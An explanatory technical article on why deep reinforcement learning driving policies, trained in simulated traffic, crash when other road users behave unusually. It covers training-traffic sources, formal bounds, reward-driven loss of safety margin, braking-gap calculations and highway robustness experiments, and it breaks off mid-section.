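# Why Deep Reinforcement Learning Driving Policies Fail When Other Road Users Behave Unusually

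## Driving policies, training traffic and unusual behaviour

A driving policy is a function that takes what an automated car observes, such as its own speed and the positions of nearby vehicles, and returns an action such as braking or steering. Deep reinforcement learning produces this function by trial and error. A neural network controls a car in a simulator and receives a numerical score, and a training algorithm adjusts the network to raise that score. Researchers call the car that the policy controls the ego vehicle. Everything the policy learns about other road users comes from the simulated traffic.

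This dependence on the simulator's traffic can cause crashes. Hoel, Wolff and Laine (2020), in *Tactical Decision-Making in Autonomous Driving by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation*, trained a policy to drive a truck on a simulated one-way highway where every other car had a desired speed between 15 and 35 metres per second (54 to 126 km/h). The policy learned to drive in that traffic almost without collisions. When they put a stopped car in the truck's lane, the truck braked too late and hit it. A stopped car is an ordinary hazard on a real highway, but it was unusual for this policy because it differed from the training traffic.

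### How trial and error produces a policy

In the truck experiment, the state was the positions and speeds, at one moment, of the truck and of the surrounding vehicles, which the policy could observe up to 200 metres away. The policy could choose from ten actions. Nine combined a slight acceleration, a slight deceleration or a steady speed with keeping or changing lane, and the tenth was hard braking at 4 m/s². After every step, the simulator gave the policy a reward, which is a number. The reward was higher when the truck drove faster. It was reduced by 10 for a collision or for leaving the road, by 10 for following too closely or forcing another driver into an emergency stop, and by 1 for each lane change.

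A policy that chased only the next reward would drive badly, since speeding up now may mean a crash in five seconds. Training therefore aims at the return, the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less:

R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Hoel and colleagues set the discount factor γ to 0.99 and used one-second steps, so a reward 100 seconds away counted a little over a third as much as an immediate one. The policy is the rule for choosing an action in each state, and the best policy has the highest expected return.

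Their basic method was a Deep Q-Network (DQN), a neural network that estimates the return of each possible action. At first the truck acts at random. After each action, the simulator moves all vehicles forward by one second and gives a new state and a reward. The network then shifts its estimate for that action towards the reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the new state. Over millions of steps, these corrections lower the estimates for the earlier decisions that led to a crash. The truck learned quite early to brake behind slower vehicles, and later to overtake them. Five million steps took 36 hours on a desktop computer. Much of the newer work instead uses Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which makes an action more likely if it turned out better than expected and less likely if it turned out worse.

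In the standard formalism, described in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024), the behaviour of other drivers is part of the transition function, which gives the probability of each possible next state given the present state and the action taken. The simulator computes the next state, and the policy receives only the result. The reward doesn't describe other drivers' behaviour either. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) used a reward of +1 for reaching the destination, −1 for a collision or for leaving the road, and 0 otherwise. With a reward this simple, the policy can learn what to expect of a merging van or a hesitant pedestrian only from the vans and pedestrians it trains with.

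### Where the other cars come from

Developers usually fill the simulator in one of three ways, and each leaves something out.

The oldest is to write a rule. Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing published the best-known one, the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), in 2000, in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*. It sets a car's acceleration from its speed v, its gap s to the car ahead, and the rate Δv at which it is closing that gap:

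acceleration = a [1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (g/s)²], where g = s₀ + vT + vΔv / (2√(ab))

On an empty road the last term, which represents braking, vanishes and the car speeds up until it reaches its desired speed v₀. Behind another car, the driver wants a gap g made up of a standstill distance s₀, a time headway T and an extra margin that grows with the closing speed. The constants a and b are the car's maximum acceleration and its comfortable braking rate. When the actual gap shrinks below the desired one, the braking term dominates and the car slows.

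Treiber and colleagues designed the IDM to reproduce traffic jams on German freeways, for which a single lane of identical, accident-free drivers was enough. These drivers make limited training traffic because they never look at a phone or misjudge a gap, and the formula does not cover steering. Peng, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *nuPlan-R*, object that such cars lack behavioural diversity and fail to capture how people interact. The model is also accident-free only with respect to the car ahead in the same lane. Waymax, a simulator built on recordings from the robotaxi company Waymo, can steer IDM cars along recorded human paths, where they sometimes swerve into the ego vehicle. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, reviewed their policy's 187 collisions in that simulator and attributed 55.6% to unavoidable behaviour of this sort.

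In log replay, by contrast, the other road users repeat trajectories that a sensor-equipped car recorded on real streets, so their behaviour is human, but they do not react to the ego vehicle. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) compares it to stepping into a video replay, where the traffic is "completely indifferent to your actions." If the ego vehicle brakes earlier than the recorded driver did, the car behind may drive into it. Cornelisse and colleagues therefore count at-fault collisions, which the ego vehicle causes, separately from the rest. One of their policies collided in 2.7% of replayed scenarios and was at fault in 2.1%. Replay also becomes less coherent the further the ego vehicle strays from the recorded route. A car that enters the recording late may appear on top of the ego vehicle, so *DriveZero* (2026), from the carmaker Xiaomi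 EV, adds such a car only while the ego vehicle is within 5 metres of its logged position.

The recordings are also limited in what they contain. Each shows only one of the ways events could have unfolded, and Wu, Rangesh and colleagues (2026) point out in *TerraZero* that logged miles consist largely of lane following, gentle curves and routine stops, with few aggressive cut-ins or near misses.

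In self-play, copies of the policy under training drive all or most of the vehicles. This traffic reacts, and it becomes more competent as the policy improves, so harder interactions arise without anyone scripting them. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues at Apple ran self-play on a very large scale in a simulator called Gigaflow. Their policy covered 1.6 billion kilometres in worlds of up to 150 road users, with one network controlling every car, truck, cyclist and pedestrian. To vary the copies' driving, the group gave each one a random weighting of the reward terms. Some drove cautiously, others tended to run red lights, and a rare few drove against the flow of traffic. Each copy had access to its own weighting but not to the others'.

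Self-play has no human drivers. Many ways of driving satisfy a reward for arriving safely, so copies of one policy can settle on habits that work among themselves but not with people. Cornelisse and colleagues call these conventions "alien". Self-play also contains only the kinds of road user that the designer includes. Wu and colleagues, at the simulation company Applied Intuition, criticise Gigaflow for having no construction zones, crashed vehicles or jaywalkers, and their own simulator adds all three using rules.

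Researchers increasingly combine the three kinds of traffic. The DriveZero simulator can run replayed, rule-based and self-play road users in one scene. In the Xiaomi team's reported training set-up, most background cars follow an approximation of IDM, a few may brake in front of the ego vehicle, and pedestrians repeat their recorded movements. For road deployment, the team switches to self-play because, it argues, rule-based and replayed cars do not respond as real drivers do. Some testers also use traffic controlled by neural networks trained on recordings of human driving. *Driving is a Game* (2025) uses one such model alongside replay and IDM because it can behave more like a human driver than a fixed rule can. Wu and colleagues consider most of these models poorly suited to reinforcement learning training because they react weakly to the ego vehicle or drift over long simulations.

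### Absent behaviour and rare behaviour

The training distribution is the set of situations and behaviours that occurred in training, together with how often each occurred. A behaviour is out-of-distribution (OOD) when it never occurred in training, or occurred so rarely that the policy had little chance to learn from it. Absent and rare behaviours call for different remedies.

The training traffic did not include a stopped car. Training longer in the same simulator does little to fix this, because it adds more of the same traffic. Someone has to notice the omission and change the simulator.

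Examples of rare behaviour exist in the training data, but ordinary examples far outnumber them. This happened in Gigaflow even though its designers had taken care to include variety. As the policy improved, orderly driving between intersections came to dominate the data. PPO also trains a second network, the critic, to predict the return, and the policy learns almost nothing from samples where that prediction is already accurate. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues therefore discarded up to 80% of the samples, keeping those where an action had turned out measurably better or worse than predicted. This concentrates learning on uncommon moments, but it cannot help with behaviour that never occurred in training.

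No fixed frequency separates rare behaviour from familiar behaviour, and OOD situations are not necessarily dangerous. Neural networks often cope with situations they did not meet in training. The Gigaflow policy had trained only among copies of itself, yet it had only 15 collisions in 1,118 scenarios among the IDM cars of nuPlan, a benchmark built from recorded drives. The Gigaflow paper attributes most of these collisions to faulty starting positions or sensor noise. However, an ordinary policy does not indicate when a situation is unfamiliar. As Hoel and colleagues stress, it always outputs a decision, whether or not it has experienced anything similar.

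### Kinds of unusual behaviour

Some behaviour is unusual because a familiar quantity takes an unfamiliar value. Zero speed was one example. Hoel and colleagues also sent a car past the truck at 55 m/s, when no car in training had a desired speed above 35 m/s, and the truck pulled out in front of it. *Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation for Tactical Decision-Making in Intersections* (2020) describes a simulated crossing where a car approaching at 20 m/s, faster than any in training, caused a collision in the same way. Braking harder than the training traffic ever did is another example.

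Other road users also break rules. Two of the Gigaflow policy's 15 nuPlan collisions happened after another vehicle violated a traffic light. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) reports a head-on crash in the CARLA simulator that began when a computer-controlled car drove into oncoming traffic. Whether a policy has encountered such behaviour depends on its training traffic, which included a few wrong-way drivers in Gigaflow but none on the truck's one-way highway.

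Some road users do nothing wrong at first but fail to react when the ego vehicle brakes or swerves. Four of the nuPlan collisions involved pedestrians who walked into a car that had stopped or was already taking evasive action. In CARLA, pedestrians and cyclists who darted into the road and ignored the car's manoeuvre accounted for 20% of the same policy's reported infractions. Some of this behaviour is an artefact of crude simulation, since few real pedestrians walk into a stationary car, but real drivers do get distracted and fail to slow down for a merging vehicle.

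New combinations of familiar acts are the hardest kind of unusual behaviour to list in advance. *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026), from the self-driving truck developer PlusAI, gives the example of a driver who hesitates on the on-ramp and then darts forward, while a neighbouring vehicle drifts over and the car in front brakes hard. A policy may have encountered each of these many times but never all three within a second. Checking whether every speed and gap lies within the range seen in training would not reveal anything odd. PlusAI deliberately produces such combinations, for example by making 60% of the simulated drivers attempt a lane change at once.

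These kinds overlap (the car at 55 m/s was surely speeding too), but all of them are behavioural perturbations, meaning changes in how other road users act. They differ from sensor noise, which, in the terms of Schott and colleagues, alters the observation but not the world. A behavioural perturbation alters what happens next even though the observation is correct. The truck's policy, for example, had the exact position and speed of the stopped car.

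A sharper bend or a wet road also changes what happens next, but the change is in the map or weather rather than in another road user's conduct. Sisask and colleagues trained on a map of Tartu, in Estonia, and suspect that their policy stopped halfway through tight turns in CARLA because its training had included no turns like those. That would be an OOD failure without an unusual driver. They also list hidden objects and detection errors as an unsolved problem. Several of these things can go wrong together on a real road, so an investigator has to examine each crash individually before blaming another driver's behaviour. Unusual behaviour is a malicious attack only if someone chooses it to make the policy fail, so braking hard for a dog doesn't count.

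### Reinforcement learning in current driving systems

Charraut, Jaeger and colleagues note in *Announcing OpenGigaflow* that path planners in automated cars were long based usually on rules and imitation of human drivers. Commercial systems now use reinforcement learning too, nearly always combined with other methods. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a training loop in which the driving model receives rewards and penalties in simulation. Waymo also trains on data from its cars' own trips and compresses large models into smaller ones that fit in the vehicle. A separate onboard layer then checks each proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws. PlusAI combines self-play with more than 7 million miles of expert human driving, and also checks the planner's candidate trajectories for collisions before the truck follows one.

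In most experiments, the policy controls the car without these checks to overrule a bad action, so its crash rate in simulation does not indicate how often a deployed car would crash. The company accounts do not show how much of a car's behaviour comes from reinforcement learning.

Xiaomi uses reinforcement learning to train a teacher policy that receives exact positions from the simulator. A second network, which has only cameras, then learns to copy the teacher's trajectories. Momenta (2026), a supplier of driving software, announced in April 2026 that its R7 model had entered mass production. S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *Auto China 2026* (2026) describes R7 as a reinforcement learning world model. For its earlier R6 model, Momenta cites reinforcement learning together with over 3 billion kilometres of real-world driving data. Tesla's *Article 39*, a page on the regulation of its FSD (Supervised)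 driver-assistance system, instead describes the system's core network as learning to imitate safe, high-quality human driving.

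## How unusual behaviour defeats a policy that was safe in training

### Other drivers as part of the environment

The habits of other drivers form part of the transition function, P(s′ | s, a), where s is the present state, a the ego vehicle's action and s′ the next state. Physics alone does not settle which state comes next. Suppose the ego vehicle follows a van 20 metres ahead, at the same speed. If nobody touches a pedal, the gap one second later is still 20 metres. If the van brakes at 6 m/s², the gap is 17 metres. The transition function therefore averages the physical dynamics over everything the van's driver might do:

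P(s′ | s, a) = Σ h(u | s) · D(s′ | s, a, u), summed over u

Here u is a joint action of all the other road users, h(u | s) is the probability that they take it in state s, and D is the physical dynamics, which give the probability of s′ once everyone has acted. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) proves that a learner among agents with fixed habits faces a single-agent problem with exactly this transition function. The best policy in that problem is the best response to those particular agents.

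If the van's driver starts braking hard ten times as often, h changes and therefore so does P. D stays the same because the road, tyres and brakes have not changed. A change in another driver's habits has the same effect on the policy as a change in physics. The policy now faces a different problem from the one it was trained on, however well it learned to solve the original.

A modest change in P can be enough to make a trained policy fail. In *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning via OOD Dynamics Detection in Autonomous Driving System*, Gardille and Ahmad (2023) trained an emergency-braking policy in the CARLA simulator. Ten times a second, the policy received the car's speed and its distance to an obstacle, and chose to brake or accelerate. When they raised the car's acceleration by 10%, the policy sometimes hit the obstacle. They altered the ego vehicle and not another driver, and they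 give no collision rate, so the experiment doesn't show how often unusual behaviour by other drivers would cause a collision.

The proof requires the other agents' habits to stay fixed, but in self-play they change. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, notes that each agent's transition function then keeps changing as the others learn, even if the underlying environment does not. Real drivers also have memories and intentions. Garrido-Merchán shows that when an agent's behaviour depends on a memory that the learner cannot observe, the same visible state can lead to different futures. A distracted driver and an attentive one, both doing 25 m/s in the next lane, look identical to a policy that receives only positions and speeds. The policy must respond to both in the same way, based on the mix of drivers who had those positions and speeds in training.

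Many changes in h do no harm. *Markov Potential Game and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a merging policy that had no collisions in 500 test scenarios when the cars around it used learned policies, and still had none when they followed IDM. The harm depends on how often the behaviour differs and how serious the consequences are when it does.

### How much a small difference can cost

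Comparing two runs of the same policy, one in the training traffic and one in new traffic, gives a bound on the damage that rare differences in behaviour can do. Suppose that in every state the behaviour of the other road users differs with probability at most δ per step. (Formally, the total variation distance between the two transition functions, which is the largest gap between the probabilities they assign to any set of next states, is at most δ.) The runs can then be paired so that, if they have been identical so far, they stay identical for one more step with probability at least 1 − δ.

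After T steps, the two runs are still identical with probability at least (1 − δ)ᵀ. Identical runs either both contain a crash or both contain none. Any extra crashes must therefore come from runs that have diverged, which gives

increase in crash probability ≤ 1 − (1 − δ)ᵀ ≤ Tδ

With 300 steps and δ = 0.0001, the crash probability rises by at most 3 percentage points. (The middle expression gives 2.96.)

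Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, prove the central claim, that the two runs keep at least a share 1 − δ of their overlap at each step. They also construct a case that exactly meets their bound, in which every deviation leads to an inescapable bad state. On the road, this would be traffic where every deviation causes a crash. Proving a better bound requires some knowledge of what the deviations do.

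The bound quickly becomes useless as T or δ grows. Over 300 steps, or five minutes of driving at one step per second, a δ of 1 in 300 already gives a limit of 100 percentage points. An hour at δ = 0.0001 gives a limit of 36 points, or 30 with the more exact formula. More nearby drivers also raise δ. If each of 20 nearby cars independently deviates with probability 0.0001, δ is about 0.002, and the exact formula gives a limit of 45 points over 300 steps. A driver who habitually follows at half the usual distance deviates at nearly every step, so δ is close to 1 and the bound provides no guarantee.

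Lobel and Parr find the same problem in the simulation lemma, the standard bound on how much a policy's expected return can differ between two environments. With a discount factor of 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the older version bounds the error at 99% of the largest possible return, while theirs bounds it at about 50%. The older bound is looser because its proof in effect counts a new divergence at every step, even after the two runs have already diverged, so the probabilities it adds up can total more than 1.

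δ also fails to distinguish harmless differences from dangerous ones. If every leading car braked 0.01 m/s² harder than in training, no next state would match exactly and δ would equal 1, even though the change would be too small to notice. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove in *Dual-Frontier* that two environments can differ as much as this measure allows while every policy earns the same return in both. They study agents that plan with a learned model of the world, but the mathematics applies to any pair of transition functions, including those of simulated and real traffic. They also prove that an arbitrarily small difference can reverse which of two actions looks better. This requires the two actions to be nearly tied, so choosing the wrong one reduces the return only slightly.

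Zhu and colleagues give an exact formula for the gap between a policy's real and modelled returns, which is more informative than the bound. It adds up the modelling errors at every step in the states that the policy actually reaches, weighting each error by how much the future depends on it. Odd braking by a car directly ahead may decide the whole drive, but the same braking two lanes away and far behind adds almost nothing to the gap. To use any of these formulas, an engineer needs to know how real drivers differ from simulated ones in the states that matter, including rare states with little data.

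### Why a clean test misses rare behaviour

A policy's crash rate combines how often each behaviour occurs with how badly the policy handles it:

crash rate = Σ p(b) · f(b), summed over behaviours b

Here p(b) is the share of episodes in which behaviour b occurs, and f(b) is the probability that the policy crashes in such an episode. b can stand for everything notable that the other road users do in an episode, so that no episode is counted twice.

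If a sharp cut-in makes a policy crash 40% of the time and occurs in 1 of 10,000 episodes, it adds 0.004 percentage points to the crash rate. If it occurs in 1 of 100 episodes, it adds 0.4 percentage points. The policy and its weakness are the same, but these crashes happen a hundred times as often.

Testers usually draw their test episodes from the same simulator as the training episodes, so the cut-in is as rare in testing as it was in training, where the policy had little opportunity to learn from it. A test of 1,000 episodes has a 96% chance of containing no crash caused by the cut-in, and a test of 10,000 still has a two-in-three chance of containing none. A tester would need about 75,000 episodes for a 95% chance of seeing at least one such crash.

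If a policy has no crashes in 1,000 independent episodes, the tester can say with 95% confidence that its crash rate is below about 0.3%. But this holds only for traffic with the same p(b). It would be false for traffic with one such cut-in in every 100 episodes, because crashes from the cut-ins alone would push the rate above 0.3%.

Training gives rare behaviour little weight too, because the expected return is a sum weighted by p(b). With the 10-point collision penalty that Hoel and colleagues used, and leaving aside discounting and the rewards lost after a crash, the rare cut-in would lower the expected return by 0.0004 points per episode. A policy that gave up 0.001 points of speed reward per episode to avoid that loss would score worse than one that ignored the cut-in. So a policy can fail to guard against the cut-in even if its training worked perfectly.

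Averages can also hide a decline during a test. *Assessing the Impact of Distribution Shift on Reinforcement Learning Performance* (Fujimoto, Suetterlein and colleagues, 2024) gives a hypothetical example of three agents that all have an average return of 10 while conditions gradually worsen. One holds steady, and another starts highest and ends lowest. Fujimoto and colleagues count replacing an agent's partners as a change of distribution, along with tampering with its observations. They recommend introducing the change at a known moment and comparing the result with an otherwise identical run without it.

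The equivalent for driving is to measure f(b) directly. If the tester makes the cut-in happen in every episode, 100 episodes should produce about 40 crashes. This exposes the weakness with few episodes, but somebody first has to think of testing the cut-in. To calculate a crash rate from the result, the tester also needs p(b) for real roads.

### How a reward for speed uses up the safety margin

Most driving rewards include something for speed, since a policy rewarded only for avoiding collisions could park. Toadere (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of DQN and QR-DQN in Traffic Simulation*, a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, used a typical reward. At each step, the car received up to 0.4 for speed and 0.1 for driving in the rightmost lane, and it lost 1 if it crashed. A crash also ended the episode, so the car received no further reward. A fellow student, Zwetsloot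 (2025), used the same highway simulator in *Evaluating the robustness of DQN and QR-DQN under domain randomization*. He notes that the reward for reckless speed could occasionally make up for an early crash, and that some of his trained policies made this trade-off.

Such a reward does not directly favour a long following gap. Two cars at the same speed receive the same reward whether they are 10 or 40 metres behind the car ahead. The policy can gain reward by braking later when approaching a slower car, or by moving into a smaller space in the next lane and overtaking sooner. Both leave the ego vehicle with less room. The risk of a crash discourages this, but only to the extent that the risk exists in the training traffic. If no simulated driver ever brakes harder than 5 m/s², any distance beyond what such braking requires reduces reward without preventing a crash, so training tends to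 remove it. A designer can add a penalty for following too closely, as Hoel and colleagues did, but must then decide which gap is long enough.

Little of the margin may remain. In a hypothetical example, two cars travel at 25 m/s (90 km/h), 10 metres apart. When the leader brakes, the ego vehicle responds after 0.5 seconds and brakes at 6 m/s².

If the leader brakes at 5 m/s², it slows by 2.5 m/s during the delay, and the gap shrinks to about 9.4 metres. The ego vehicle then brakes 1 m/s² harder than the leader, so the closing speed of 2.5 m/s falls to zero over the next 2.5 seconds. In that time the gap shrinks by another 3.1 metres, to a minimum of 6.25 metres.

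Suppose instead that the leader brakes at 8 m/s². After the delay, the gap is 9 metres and the closing speed is 4 m/s. The leader is braking 2 m/s² harder than the ego vehicle, so the closing speed keeps rising. After a further t seconds, the gap is 9 − 4t − t² metres, which reaches zero at about t = 1.6. The cars collide about 2.1 seconds after the leader began to brake, at a relative speed of about 7.2 m/s (26 km/h).

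The safe gap would have been the difference between the two cars' stopping distances. The ego vehicle needs 25 × 0.5 + 25²/(2 × 6) = 64.6 metres to stop and the leader needs 25²/(2 × 8) = 39.1 metres, a difference of about 25.5 metres. *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* (Yan, Cui and colleagues, 2026) uses the same subtraction in a safe-distance rule that restricts its policies' actions.

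| Leader's braking | Result with a 10-metre gap | Gap needed to avoid contact |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s² | No contact; gap stays at or above 6.25 m | 3.75 m |
| 6 m/s² | Contact after 3.6 s at 3.0 m/s | 12.5 m |
| 7 m/s² | Contact after 2.5 s at 5.5 m/s | 19.9 m |
| 8 m/s² | Contact after 2.1 s at 7.2 m/s | 25.5 m |

The required gap more than triples when the leader's braking rises from 5 to 6 m/s², because the ego vehicle can then no longer brake harder than the leader. In traffic that never brakes harder than 5 m/s², a policy that keeps a 10-metre gap has more than twice the room it needs, so it would look cautious and never crash. The same policy would crash in traffic that brakes only slightly harder.

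In the 8 m/s² case, braking can no longer prevent the collision by the time the leader's brake lights come on. The error came earlier, when the policy kept a gap of only 10 metres behind a car that was behaving normally. An uncertainty estimate that rises only once the leader brakes hard would therefore come too late to prevent this crash, although slowing down could still make it less severe.

### Values for states the policy never visited

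Short margins can cause a crash even if the policy reacts as well as possible. Often the policy also reacts badly, because the unusual behaviour has produced a state that did not occur in training.

Training a DQN adjusts the network's weights to reduce the average error of its return estimates over a store of past experiences. A state missing from the store contributes nothing to that average. The network still outputs a value for every action in that state, because its weights turn any input numbers into output numbers. Training never measured the error of those values, which result from fitting the weights to other states.

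In networks built from rectified linear units, a very common type, the output is made of flat pieces joined at the edges. Beyond the range of the training data, the last piece continues in a straight line, but the physics of a crash is not linear. For example, a car that brakes at 4 m/s² while approaching a slower vehicle needs 12.5 metres to match that vehicle's speed if the closing speed is 10 m/s, and 78 metres if it is 25 m/s, because the distance grows with the square of the closing speed. A network that had learned this relationship perfectly up to 10 m/s and then continued in a straight line would estimate 50 metres at 25 m/s, and a policy that relied on this estimate would start braking 28 metres too late. The truck that braked too late for a stopped car fits this pattern, although that alone does not prove the cause.

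Choosing the action with the highest estimated value favours actions whose values are overestimated. Suppose ten actions are equally good and each estimate has an independent random error. The policy picks the action with the highest estimate, which on average is about 1.5 standard deviations above the true value. Toadere describes this overestimation bias as a known weakness of DQN. Training partly corrects the error, because when the policy takes an overrated action, the outcome is worse than predicted and the algorithm lowers the estimate. Errors in states the policy first meets after training are not corrected, since the weights no longer change.

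Policies trained with PPO output action probabilities instead of comparing values when they drive, but they have the same difficulty because the weights that produce those probabilities were also fitted to other states. A network extrapolates correctly only when the pattern it learned happens to hold in the new state, as when it brakes for an unfamiliar type of vehicle that resembles a slow car.

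### How one bad action leads to stranger states

A wrong action also changes which state comes next. If the ego vehicle brakes half a second late for a car that cuts in, it ends up closer to that car, and closing on it faster, than if it had braked on time. A well-trained policy seldom gets into such positions in ordinary traffic, so it has had little training in getting out of them. Its next action is more likely to be wrong, and the state after that is likely to be even less like those in its training.

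Early training does give the car some practice with odd positions, because it acts almost at random at first. How much of this experience remains available depends on the size of the store of past experiences. Toadere trained for 50,000 steps with a store of 50,000, so nothing had to be discarded. In a run of several million steps, a store of that size would have lost the early driving long before the end. Even when they are kept, the car's early mistakes only show how the training traffic responds to them. A driver who keeps accelerating into the gap creates a sequence of events that did not occur at any point in training.

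Suppose a policy chooses a seriously wrong action once in 1,000 steps in familiar states and once in 5 steps in unfamiliar ones. Over ten steps, the chance of at least one serious mistake is about 1% in familiar states and 89% in unfamiliar ones. Even a brief event can therefore greatly raise the risk of a serious mistake if it moves the car from familiar to unfamiliar states.

This is also why the Tδ bound is so pessimistic. It counts a run as failed from the moment it diverges from its twin, because the argument guarantees nothing about the policy's behaviour after that point. In practice many runs recover. The ego vehicle may have room to brake, and other drivers may make way for it, though a policy that has learned to rely on other drivers yielding can fail when they do not.

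### Highway experiments with changed traffic

Several experiments have tested policies in a different kind of highway traffic from the kind they were trained in. The results confirm that a change in traffic can multiply the number of crashes, but they seldom separate the effect of unfamiliarity from other possible causes.

In June 2026, Yan and colleagues trained driving policies with seven learning methods on a two-lane road in CARLA. The cars around the ego vehicle were randomly aggressive, normal or cautious. Training used 24 of these cars, with gaps of 10 to 20 metres. They then tested every policy for 100 episodes at each of six densities, from 8 cars with gaps of 20 to 30 metres to 44 cars with gaps of 5 to 10 metres. The traffic drove at 5 to 6 m/s and the ego vehicle at up to 10 m/s, which is slow for a highway.

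The plain DQN's safety fell most as traffic became denser, while methods with built-in safety rules declined less. The paper's own method declined least. It combines up to 11 DQNs with the safe-distance rule, which rejects an action if the gaps around the car are too short for it. The paper shows these results only in a graph, without exact rates. The plain DQN is also a poor example of a safe policy that fails elsewhere, because it avoided collisions in only 8.6% of episodes even in ordinary two-lane traffic.

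The group's tests with forced lane changes are more revealing. When the ego vehicle came close to a car in the next lane, that car had a 1 in 9 chance of suddenly moving over if its driver was aggressive and a 1 in 27 chance if the driver was cautious. The cars followed this fixed random rule and did not try to cause a crash, although the paper calls the scenes adversarial. One comparison method, which works down a DQN's ranking of actions until it finds one that passes a safety check, avoided collisions in all ordinary two-lane episodes but in only 38.0% of those with forced lane changes. The success rate of the group's own method fell from 100% to 92.9%. On a multi-lane road, that method's collision rate rose from zero to 13.4%.

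Forced lane changes cut the share of collision-free episodes from 97.3% to 62.0% for a plain DQN merging from an on-ramp. But two methods each did better with forced lane changes in one task. One of them, which lets a rule-based driver take over in danger, rose from 48.2% to 85.3% when merging. Whether performance improves or worsens therefore depends on the method and the task, not only on how rough the traffic is.

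The policies had probably encountered these lane changes in training, since the paper reports training scores for the same scenes. If so, the behaviour remains dangerous even after practice, which means f(b) is high. A plausible physical reason is that a safety check can block the ego vehicle's own moves but cannot stop a neighbouring vehicle from moving over and instantly removing the gap.

Toadere's thesis gives exact rates for traffic that differed from training. He used HighwayEnv, a simple highway simulator, with three lanes, 50 other cars and the controlled car driving at 14 to 30 m/s. He compared a DQN with a Quantile Regression DQN (QR-DQN), which uses 50 values called quantiles to estimate the spread of possible returns for each action. The standard QR-DQN averages all 50 quantiles when it chooses an action. Toadere also built two risk-averse versions, one that averages only the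 worst 10% and one that averages only the worst 40%.

He trained each version five times, for 50,000 steps, with different random seeds. He then ran 1,000 test episodes per trained policy in the original traffic and in four variants: four lanes, six lanes, more aggressive drivers, and 50% higher density. The table gives average collision rates, with standard errors across the five training runs.

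| Policy | Training traffic | Six lanes | Aggressive drivers | Denser traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 20.4% ± 5.9 | 20.8% ± 4.7 | 24.5% ± 5.3 | 81.4% ± 1.5 |
| QR-DQN | 15.4% ± 3.2 | 5.6% ± 1.7 | 25.0% ± 3.2 | 86.8% ± 2.9 |
| QR-DQN, worst 10% | 5.7% ± 1.7 | 6.6% ± 3.1 | 13.0% ± 2.2 | 84.6% ± 1.6 |
| QR-DQN, worst 40% | 8.7% ± 1.4 | 2.6% ± 0.3 | 20.1% ± 2.4 | 83.9% ± 0.8 |

Aggressive drivers roughly doubled the collision rate of both risk-averse versions. The DQN's rate also rose, but by less than the uncertainty in its figures, so the increase may be due to chance. In denser traffic every version crashed in more than four out of five episodes, and choosing actions cautiously, which had helped in the training traffic, made almost no difference. Extra lanes left the DQN's collision rate unchanged and cut the standard QR-DQN's by nearly two thirds, which shows that unfamiliar traffic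 can also be easier.

None of these policies was safe even in its own training traffic, where the best crashed in 5.7% of episodes. They were also trained for only 1% of the steps that Hoel and colleagues gave their truck. Denser traffic is harder for any driver, and Toadere did not train a policy at the higher density for comparison, so it is unclear how much of the jump to more than 80% comes from unfamiliarity and how much from difficulty.

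The thesis also shows that choosing a policy by its average return can mean choosing the more dangerous one. On four lanes, the standard QR-DQN had a slightly higher average return than the version that considered the worst 40% (32.6 against 32.4), but it crashed almost twice as often, in 5.2% of episodes against 2.7%.

Other tests give mixed results on traffic density. Toadere cites an experiment by Nugroho, Setiadi and Islam in which a DQN trained among 40 cars had a success rate of about 90% with 20 cars and 61% with 80. By contrast, Polovina varied the number of cars from 10 to 130 and found little change in another of the Delft theses, *Evaluating the Robustness of SAC under Distributional Shifts in Driving Domain* (2025). He used Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), an algorithm that rewards a policy for keeping its actions somewhat random so that it explores more. Four of his five versions crashed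 in at most 4% of episodes, however many cars there were. The fifth, which had almost no bonus for randomness, crashed in 12% to 22%, with no steady trend as cars were added.

The two Delft theses may have tested different things. Polovina changed the number of cars, while Toadere changed a separate density setting, which Zwetsloot describes as controlling how closely cars cluster around the ego vehicle. Adding cars to a long road does not necessarily leave less room around the ego vehicle.

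When Polovina also removed lanes and made the drivers aggressive, crash rates differed widely between his policies. The version with almost no randomness bonus crashed in 64% to 71% of episodes, versions with a moderate bonus in 4% to 16%, and the version that tuned the bonus automatically in 0% to 3%. Wider exploration may have taken the successful policies through more of the awkward states that aggressive traffic produces. But the version that failed had also learned the least in ordinary training, so it may have failed partly because it was already weak.

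## Policies that rely on other drivers' cooperation

A driver joining a busy road often starts to move over before the gap is long enough, because the car behind will probably slow down. In self-play, the car behind is a copy of the merging policy and has learned to slow down, so the merge succeeds. A human driver may instead hold a steady speed, which is not reckless and is unusual only compared with how the copies drive. The merge that always worked in self-play then ends in a crash.

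### How copies come to agree

If two cars reach a narrow crossing at the same moment and each can go or wait, there are four possible outcomes. Cornelisse and colleagues used a reward of +1 for arriving, −1 for a collision and 0 otherwise.

| | Other car goes | Other car waits |
|---|---|---|
| Ego vehicle goes | Crash, −1 each | Both arrive, ego vehicle first |
| Ego vehicle waits | Both arrive, other car first | Neither arrives, 0 each |

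The rule "the car on the right goes first" gets both cars across every time. So does "the car on the left goes first". One network can follow either rule, because the copy in each car can observe which side the other car is on. The car that waits gets less reward, since later rewards count for less. With a discount factor of 0.99 per tenth of a second, a two-second wait reduces its reward by 18%. But one car has to wait under either rule, so the total reward is the same.

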